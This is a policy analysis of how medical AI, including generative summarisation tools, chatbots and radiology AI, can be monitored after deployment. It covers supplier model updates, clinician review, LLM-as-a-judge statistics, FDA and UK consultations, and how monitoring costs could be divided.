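Many companies build their products on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company supplies. This adds a fourth party to the developer, the hospital and the independent monitor. The supplier may never deal with the hospital, but its updates can change what the hospital's doctors read. For example, an update that makes the model more concise could also make it leave out patients' allergies more often, while the product's name, interface and version number stay the same.

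Workshop participants pointed out that a product like NHS Safe Summarisation can change in several layers: the foundation model, the rules that control how the product uses it, the background information it receives, and its settings. A change in one layer can alter the effect of another. Participants thought small changes to the instructions were usually low-risk and could fit within a predetermined change control plan. They thought switching to another version of the foundation model was riskier and would usually fall outside such a plan. Adding trusted documents for the model to consult could, in their view, improve the product but would still need a structured evaluation.

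In August 2026, the FDA opened a consultation on these problems with a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the device's developer must evaluate the finished product, even if another company supplied the model. The FDA asked which contracts and technical controls would help developers detect and respond to a supplier's model updates.

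A contract can secure quite a lot, but each term has a limit.

| Term | What it secures | What it cannot secure |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed model version | The model stays the same until the developer switches | The version will not remain available forever |
| Notice before an update | Time to test the new version | The new version may still be worse |
| A version number with every output | Staff can link a rise in errors to an update | Changes that the supplier does not number stay hidden |
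| A period in which both versions run | A direct comparison, and a way back | There is no way back once the old version is gone |

The hospital's contract is usually with the developer, so these terms help only if the developer has matching terms with the supplier. A small developer may have little bargaining power with a very large AI company. In Britain, the National Commission recommended that contracts between developers and health care providers set out both sides' risk controls and regulatory commitments. HTN reports that the commission did not want frontline staff to bear all the responsibility after deployment.

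Developers can also test for unannounced changes, for example by running the same 200 patient records through the product every night and looking for a rise in serious errors. Like the repeat tests described earlier, this would reveal only changes in the software. Clinicians would also have to check 200 summaries a night, which would take about 33 hours at ten minutes each.

The FDA has suggested a voluntary master file, in which a supplier would give the agency confidential information about its model. Developers could refer to the file, with permission, when they apply for authorisation. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing one would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each developer would still have to show that its own device is safe and effective. The file could help FDA reviewers, but hospitals would not be able to read it.

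### Clinicians reviewing a sample

The most direct way to monitor free text is for clinicians to compare a random sample of outputs with the patients' records, but this is slow. Suppose that 2% of a tool's summaries contain a serious error and a hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 4%, using a test at the 5% level. Clinicians would have to review about 1,140 summaries from before the change and another 1,140 from after it. At ten minutes per summary, each set would take 190 hours.

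Reviewers also disagree. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), all but two of whom work for Google, write that two physicians' ratings commonly diverge by 30–40% or more. A written scoring guide should help, and so should a narrower question, such as "Does the summary list every allergy in the record?", which leaves less to opinion than rating quality out of five.

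Clinicians' edits are easier to collect, although a fall in edits can mean either better summaries or less careful reading. Complaints are easier still to collect, but Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues doubt that complaints alone are enough. They also point out that people change how they use a generative tool as they gain experience. A doctor who began by asking for a summary may later ask whether a drug is safe to stop, a request that the original tests may not have covered. The error rate could then rise even if the model and the patients stay the same.

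### A second model as judge

Clinicians have little time to grade a model's output, so developers increasingly use another model to do it, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. The judge receives the patient's record, the summary and a scoring guide, and returns a score for each item in the guide. It can grade every summary instead of a sample.

Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues recommend using a judge from a different model family than the system being tested. They warn that judges tend to favour long answers and answers similar to their own, and can reproduce mistakes in the human ratings used to build them. They consider expert ratings essential for checking a judge, but give no figure for how often judges and clinicians agree.

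Even a high agreement figure would not be conclusive. The table compares two judges on 1,000 summaries, including 50 in which clinicians found serious errors.

| | Judge A approves everything | Judge B looks for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Bad summaries caught | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Good summaries rejected | 0 of 950 | 48 of 950 |
| Agreement with clinicians | 95% | 94% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.55 |

Judge A is useless and has the higher agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance:

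kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is 87% for Judge B because both the judge and the clinicians approve most summaries. Kappa still combines two kinds of mistake in one number, so a hospital should ask separately what share of serious errors the judge catches and what share of good summaries it rejects. It should also ask how well clinicians agreed with each other on the same summaries, since a judge is unlikely to agree closely with clinicians who often disagree among themselves.

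With Judge B, clinicians would read the 88 summaries it rejected instead of all 1,000, and would find 40 of the 50 bad ones. The other 10 would be among the 912 it approved, so clinicians would still need to review a random sample of those.

The workshop participants saw practical value in AI judges but warned that a judge may make the same mistakes as the system it evaluates. For example, both models might misread the same abbreviation, and the judge would then approve the error every time. Also, if the supplier updates the judge and makes it stricter, the measured error rate will rise even though the summaries are no worse. Developers therefore need to keep the judge's version fixed, or have the new version regrade some old summaries before comparing error rates across months.

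### The FDA's contract with Cognita Imaging

Using several judges can reduce the bias of a single judge. The FDA is paying the company Cognita Imaging $1.29 million to test such a panel on radiology reports, according to *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026). The contract runs for 18 months from 22 June 2026, so it should end in December 2027.

Several LLMs will grade reports written by radiologists and by AI from about one million patient exams in the United States. Where the differences are large or clinically important, radiologists will determine whether the error came from the AI that drafted the report or the LLMs that graded it. The team will compare results across patient groups, care settings, scanner makers and rare conditions.

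The project's main attraction is its size. The usual studies, in which radiologists read a few hundred cases, will probably include no examples of a condition that affects one patient in 10,000, while a million exams should include about 100. The whole contract costs $1.29 per exam, which would pay for little of a radiologist's time.

Whether a panel helps depends on how independent its members are. Suppose three judges each miss 20% of serious errors, and radiologists review every report that at least one judge flags. The table shows how many of these errors all three would miss.

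| How the judges' misses are related | Errors that all three miss |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8% |
| Half of each judge's misses are shared by all | About 10% |
| Identical | 20% |

In the middle row, all the judges miss the same 10% of errors, so adding a fourth or fifth judge with the same blind spots would barely help. Disagreement among the judges cannot reveal these errors either. Radiologists could find them by reading a random sample of the reports that every judge approved, which would give the project its most useful result.

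Cognita also has a commercial interest in the study. It belongs to Mosaic Clinical Technologies, part of the wider Radiology Partners business, and its co-founders lead the study. This interest matters less for developing a method than for judging products. If the FDA later relies on the panel to assess reports from Cognita's own group or its competitors, someone else should check the panel first.

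### Tools outside device law

Some tools that make the same kinds of error as NHS Safe Summarisation are not legally medical devices. Ambient voice technology, for example, listens to a consultation and writes the notes. Under MHRA guidance reported by HTN, some of these products are not regulated as devices if they are intended only to transcribe or summarise the conversation, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review.

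A tool that drafts clinical text may be left outside device law on the reasoning that a clinician checks the text. But a clinician who signs 30 letters a day may miss an invented dose, which can harm a patient whatever the product's legal status. The developer of an unregulated tool has no duty under device law to run a surveillance system or report serious incidents. In England, the hospital still has to manage the risk under the NHS standard for health IT, so most of the monitoring falls to the party with the fewest cases and the least knowledge of the model.

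The boundary is less clear in the United States. Covington notes that the FDA's discussion paper does not settle which generative functions count as devices, and quotes the agency's remark that "some or all" of those now in use may fall outside the focus of its oversight.

Even products covered by device law are not guaranteed close scrutiny. The National Commission found that many British developers declare their own AI products to be Class I, the lowest-risk class. As a result, little is known about these products' risks and benefits, and the commission thought some might need more oversight before they are used.

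### Chatbots with no hospital in between

When somebody at home asks a chatbot about chest pain, no operator monitors the answer. The developer can see the conversation but rarely learns the diagnosis, and the hospital that later treats the patient may not know about the conversation. A chatbot that its developer does not offer for a medical purpose is usually outside medical device law, even if many people ask it about their symptoms.

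A chatbot can fail by sending too few people to hospital or too many. If 10,000 users describe chest pain and 200 of them are having a heart attack, the chatbot could fail to send some of those 200, or it could send too many of the other 9,800.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks sent to hospital | 190 of 200 | 170 of 200 |
| Other users sent to hospital | 2,000 | 500 |
| Total sent to hospital | 2,190 | 670 |

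Chatbot B avoids 1,500 unnecessary visits but misses 20 more heart attacks. Its developer can count only the bottom row, where the change might look like a welcome fall in false alarms.

Developers can have doctors review a sample of conversations, or test the chatbot on simulated patients. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues describe simulated users who hold back important details at first, to see whether the model asks the right questions. Developers can repeat such tests after every update, but to learn what happened to real users, they would need to follow up with them or link conversations to medical records, which raises privacy problems. Utah's prescribing pilots are easier to supervise because doctors review cases and the companies report to the state.

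### The FDA's consultation

The FDA's consultation ran from 18 August to 19 October 2026. Its discussion paper contains 26 questions and is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. The paper sorts functions by how much harm a wrong output could cause and by how independently they act, from giving information to acting without supervision. It also suggests testing devices somewhat as medical schools test doctors, with standard competence tests followed by an evaluation in clinical conditions.

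The most important question for monitoring in the FDA's request for feedback on generative AI devices is whether the agency should accept more uncertainty before authorisation in return for stronger checks afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists repeated benchmark tests, clinician review of samples and monitoring for drift among the possible checks. The FDA also asked how to divide these checks between developers, clinicians, hospitals and professional bodies.

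A good argument for this trade is that nobody can test every question a user might ask. But it protects patients only if the later checks happen. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, writes that the proposals for monitoring after sale may require new legal powers, while those for testing before sale seem to fit existing processes. The FDA could therefore relax its requirements before authorisation without being able to enforce the monitoring meant to make up for it. Lenz adds that the agency has offered similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them.

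The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing health care providers want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because they consider developers best equipped to evaluate the devices. The AMA, which represents American doctors, has called for risk-based oversight.

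The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's letter, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports the two measures of risk but asks for clear criteria and worked examples. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device makers, model suppliers and health systems, wants the FDA to test specific tasks instead of general competence. That would also make monitoring easier, since hospitals could count specific errors, such as missed allergies, rather than try to measure a loss of general competence.

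The FDA is considering whether tools for patients carry more risk because patients are less able to judge an answer. The Chamber objects to presuming this, and argues that the risk depends on the safeguards between the output and a clinical decision. That argument is reasonable for a tool that prepares questions for a doctor's appointment, but much less so for a chatbot that tells someone with chest pain to stay at home, because the patient may be the only safeguard.

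Formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and key guidance followed only years later.

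## Who should monitor and who should pay

In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in use. It received more than 100 comments, according to MedTech Dive. Device makers said the existing rules were enough. Hospitals and surgeons wanted more monitoring but thought the device makers should do it.

### The responses to the FDA

AdvaMed, a medical technology trade association, told the FDA to rely on the quality-system rules that already cover all devices. It warned that duplicate or overly detailed requirements could harm safety and innovation. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes similar comments from the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, which pointed out that companies must already gather feedback, handle complaints and deal with faulty products. Olympus, which makes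 endoscopes, said manufacturers already collect device logs.

The companies are right that a second set of rules could create paperwork without protecting anyone. But the existing controls mostly respond to information that reaches the company, and a gradual decline in accuracy produces few complaints. Companies also do not always apply these controls well. RAPS lists complaint handling and feedback among the top problems FDA inspectors have noted under the revised quality rules, though those inspections cover devices in general.

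Locked models, which do not change on their own, can still get worse after sale. In the long-run studies, the veterans' risk score and all four of Kopanitsa's systems got worse although nobody changed the software. These results contradict MDMA's other suggestion, that locked models may not need monitoring after sale. Locking a model prevents a bad update, but the model can still perform worse when a hospital changes its equipment, for example by buying a new scanner.

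The American Hospital Association (AHA) wanted the FDA to require developers to monitor their devices, with anything from periodic retesting to continuous surveillance depending on the device's risk. It argued that hospitals struggle to find flaws in opaque models and that rural hospitals in particular may lack the staff for monitoring. The American College of Surgeons also wanted vendors to do the monitoring. The survey figures support the point about staff, since independent hospitals were much less likely than those in a health system to monitor their models. But requiring developers to monitor would achieve little unless hospitals had to give them the diagnoses.

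The AHA also wants the FDA to focus on tools that diagnose or treat disease and leave out "clinical decision support". Depending on how the FDA distinguished the two, Epic's sepsis model could be left out.

The informatics association AMIA gave hospitals a larger role in its letter *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real World* (2025). It called for continuous monitoring for drift as standard practice, with triggers for retesting or correcting a device. Hospital committees of informaticians, clinicians and technical experts would help oversee the work, and institutions would share their results. The letter does not discuss who would pay for this. AMIA represents informaticians, so some of its members would probably sit on the committees.

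Patients asked for different measures. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, wanted evaluations to count extra appointments, delays and distress. In a specificity figure, a false alarm counts as one error even if it leads to a second scan and a week of worry, and a developer's logs would not show either. Dan Noyes, a health care AI strategist with a chronic illness, wanted developers or hospitals to tell patients when AI contributes to their care and when a model changes.

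Nearly all the organisations supported a "risk-based" approach, but they meant different things by it. AdvaMed meant working within the existing quality rules, while the AHA wanted new duties for higher-risk devices. The Health Innovation Alliance also favoured existing tools, but accepted mandatory studies after sale for high-risk devices. The organisations may be able to agree on the riskiest products, but agreement is probably less likely on an ordinary bleed detector.

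Since then, the FDA has refused to exempt certain radiology AI from premarket review, asked how to divide the work of monitoring generative AI, and awarded ECRI its monitoring contract. The contract moves a little of the cost of monitoring to the FDA. None of these steps places a general duty on developers or hospitals to measure accuracy.

### Targeted surveillance

Coleman and Pencina propose extra surveillance only for devices that can give different outputs for the same input and whose wrong outputs could cause meaningful harm. Other devices would stay under the existing controls.

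Developers would repeat the original tests for selected devices that adapt to new data. For devices whose programming makes their outputs vary, hospitals' record systems would collect wrong outputs, safety events and signs of decline. Hospitals with the same device would pool summary results in a registry, which would send alerts to the FDA, the developer and the other hospitals. The FDA would set broad goals, and hospitals, developers and technology companies would run the system.

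Participation would be voluntary. Coleman and Pencina expect developers to join because they want to avoid lawsuits and damage to their reputations. In American law, a device maker can sometimes escape liability if it disclosed the risks and a doctor chose the device. The paper argues that this defence would not cover complex AI whose risks a doctor cannot fully assess. That gives developers a reason to find faults early, but it could also make them reluctant to collect evidence that a plaintiff might use. The paper lists financial models among the next steps to be worked out.

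Coleman and Pencina choose devices for inspection according to their design, which a developer knows before anything goes wrong. This partly avoids the circularity of inspecting only devices that have already shown a problem, since somebody would have to monitor those devices to find the problem.

However, their criterion misses many of the failures described earlier. A locked model would normally get no extra surveillance, even if it raised as many false alarms as RAPID ICH did in Denmark or a scanner upgrade disrupted its results, as happened with the breast screening tool.

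How much this matters depends on how well the criterion predicts faults. Suppose 50 of 1,000 devices develop a serious fault in use, and the FDA selects 200 devices for surveillance.

| Risk of a fault in selected devices, compared with the rest | Faulty devices under surveillance | Faulty devices outside it |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 10 | 40 |
| Three times as high | 21 | 29 |
| Ten times as high | 36 | 14 |

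A better plan would add a cheap check on every device, such as counting its scans and flags. That check would have exposed both problems. Experts could then review cases from devices with unusual counts. High-risk devices would still need regular expert review, because counts alone can miss a loss of accuracy.

### Shared responsibility in Britain

In September 2026, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare recommended giving developers, health care providers, professionals and regulators distinct duties. The table lists the recommendations most relevant to monitoring, as described by HTN and the MHRA.

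| Area | Recommendation | What its success depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Developers and providers set out their risk controls and regulatory commitments | Small hospitals' power to negotiate |
| Hospital readiness | A toolbox helps hospitals judge whether they can use a specific product safely, and they share their methods | Help for hospitals that are not ready |
| Performance reporting | Reports become more regular, and developers have a way to report declining performance | Developers' access to diagnoses |
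| Public information | Anyone can search for a device's safety record, including incidents | Figures on how much hospitals use each device |
| Penalties | Developers that break legal requirements face fines | Fines that exceed what a company saves by not monitoring |

Flashman (2026), in *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, notes that the Commission also wants a larger share of the evidence to be collected after sale. If regulators ask for less evidence before sale, patients will depend more on these monitoring arrangements.

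Sharing responsibility can leave gaps. When a hospital upgrades a scanner, the developer may expect the hospital to report the change, while the hospital expects the developer to notice its effects. A contract could close this gap by requiring the hospital to report an upgrade before it happens and the developer to retest the product within a month. Health Innovation Network's *Aligning vision and reality*, which responded to the Commission's earlier call for evidence, argued that the biggest risk was poorly defined responsibility rather than sharing itself. HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026), from the body that investigates patient safety in England, also supported shared responsibility with clear lines of accountability.

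The government accepted all 44 of the National Commission's recommendations, including staged authorisation, on 6 October 2026, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) adds that the MHRA opened applications for a new phase of the AI Airlock, its programme for testing regulation on real products, and that this phase focuses on surveillance after sale. The MHRA promised draft guidance by December 2026 on managing changes to AI devices, and a consultation in 2027 on which products count as devices and how to classify them, according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026). Accepting the recommendations does not by itself fund monitoring at any hospital.

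### The British consultation

The Commission drew partly on a public consultation that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026) reports 761 responses. Of the respondents who stated their status, 511 were individuals and 238 represented organisations. Patients, members of the public and health professionals made up 59% of the individuals. Industry and health care providers made up 37% of the organisations, and most organisations did not develop medical AI.

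Between 61% and 68% of each main group disagreed that the current framework was sufficient for post-market surveillance. Even in industry, the most satisfied group, only 23% thought it was sufficient. These answers look very different from the American trade associations' comments, although respondents were not asked what was wrong with the framework. A developer could have disagreed because the rules were unclear rather than too weak.

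The groups disagreed much more about whether regulation in general was too strict.

| Group | Too loose or somewhat loose | Too restrictive or somewhat restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and public | 77% | Not stated |
| Health professionals | 52% | 37% |
| Health care providers | 38% | 48% |
| Industry | Not stated | 65% |

Respondents also disagreed about the law on liability. Three quarters of patients and the public called it insufficient, as did about half of professionals and providers. In industry, 62% said that existing law had gaps but worked in most cases. Some respondents said the clinician should be liable when AI contributes to harm, while others chose the provider or the manufacturer.

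People chose whether to respond and could skip any question, so these percentages do not measure British public opinion. The agreement on surveillance still deserves some weight, because the same groups disagreed so widely on other questions.

### Comparing the arrangements

Whoever monitors medical AI after deployment needs the data, the skill, a reason to look for faults and enough money.

| Who monitors | Data | Skill | Incentive to find faults | Ability to bear the cost |
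|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Versions and sometimes outputs, but few diagnoses | Knows the product best | Weak, because a fault can cost sales | Good for large companies, poor for start-ups |
| Hospital | Diagnoses, but often too few cases | Varies widely | Mixed, because it wants safe care but fears lawsuits | Poor for small hospitals |
| Independent monitor | Only what others supply | Good if it can recruit specialists | Strong if its income does not depend on the verdict | Needs fees or public money |
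| Regulator | Incident reports and company records | Too few staff to monitor every device | Fairly strong, though a fault may reflect badly on its own decision | Needs fees or public money |

No single party passes all four, which is a good reason to divide the work. The developer could pay for the shared parts, such as the definition of an error and the software that extracts results. Hospitals could supply the diagnoses and receive payment for their time. An independent monitor could calculate and publish the results, and the regulator could penalise anyone who withheld data.

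This division would also save work. Suppose designing an audit takes 100 hours and running it takes 20 hours at each hospital. If 200 hospitals each did both, they would spend 24,000 hours in total. If one organisation designed the audit and each hospital only ran it, the total would be 4,100 hours.

The developer's weak incentive to look for faults is harder to fix, and making the developer pay for monitoring does not fix it. Suppose a product has a fault that would cost $2 million to correct if the developer found it. If the developer does not look, there is a 10% chance that an outsider will discover the fault, which would then cost the company $5 million. Not looking costs $0.5 million on average, so a company that considered only money would not look. If an independent monitor raised the chance of discovery to 50%, not looking would cost $2.5 million on average, and looking would be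 cheaper.

Penalties need careful design for the same reason. Fining developers for every fault would make them less willing to look for faults, while fining them for failing to monitor or for hiding the results would make them more willing. The Commission's proposal to fine developers that break legal requirements could encourage monitoring if those requirements include measuring and reporting performance.

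### Costs for small companies and hospitals

The main objection to heavy monitoring duties is that large companies can afford them more easily. Suppose monitoring a product costs $100,000 a year, however many hospitals use it, and each hospital pays $20,000 a year for the product. A company with 200 customers would spend 2.5% of its revenue from the product on monitoring, while a start-up with ten customers would spend 50%.

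A levy on sales would spread the cost more evenly. If these two companies shared the $200,000 in proportion to revenue, each would pay just under 5% of its revenue, or about $9,500 for the start-up and $190,500 for its larger rival. The rival would have reason to object to subsidising a competitor. But exempting small companies would be worse, because a product with few users can be just as dangerous to each patient as one with many.

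Heavy duties could also delay useful tools, which Coleman and Pencina list first among the dangers of bad regulation. If a tool would find 20 extra cancers a month, a six-month delay would mean 120 cancers found later or not at all. Monitoring after release need not cause such a delay, because it can start the day the hospital switches the tool on. But if monitoring cost more than the likely sales, a developer could abandon a small market, such as a rare disease. Lighter requirements for low-risk products would reduce this problem, but a rare-disease tool can also be high-risk and may need public money.

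Rich hospitals can also meet monitoring duties more easily, and Coleman and Pencina warn that expensive oversight would increase the advantage that well-funded health systems already have in buying AI. But leaving monitoring voluntary does not remove that advantage, because hospitals with less money and staff already check their models less often.

The remedy is to give money or help to the hospitals that need it. The National Academy of Medicine's *An Artificial Intelligence Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine* (2025) calls for support for organisations with few resources and for incentives for independent evaluation. Paying hospitals for each case they confirm for an independent monitor could do both. A small hospital would earn money for data that others need. The monitor would have to recheck a random sample of cases, because payment per case could encourage hospitals to rush.
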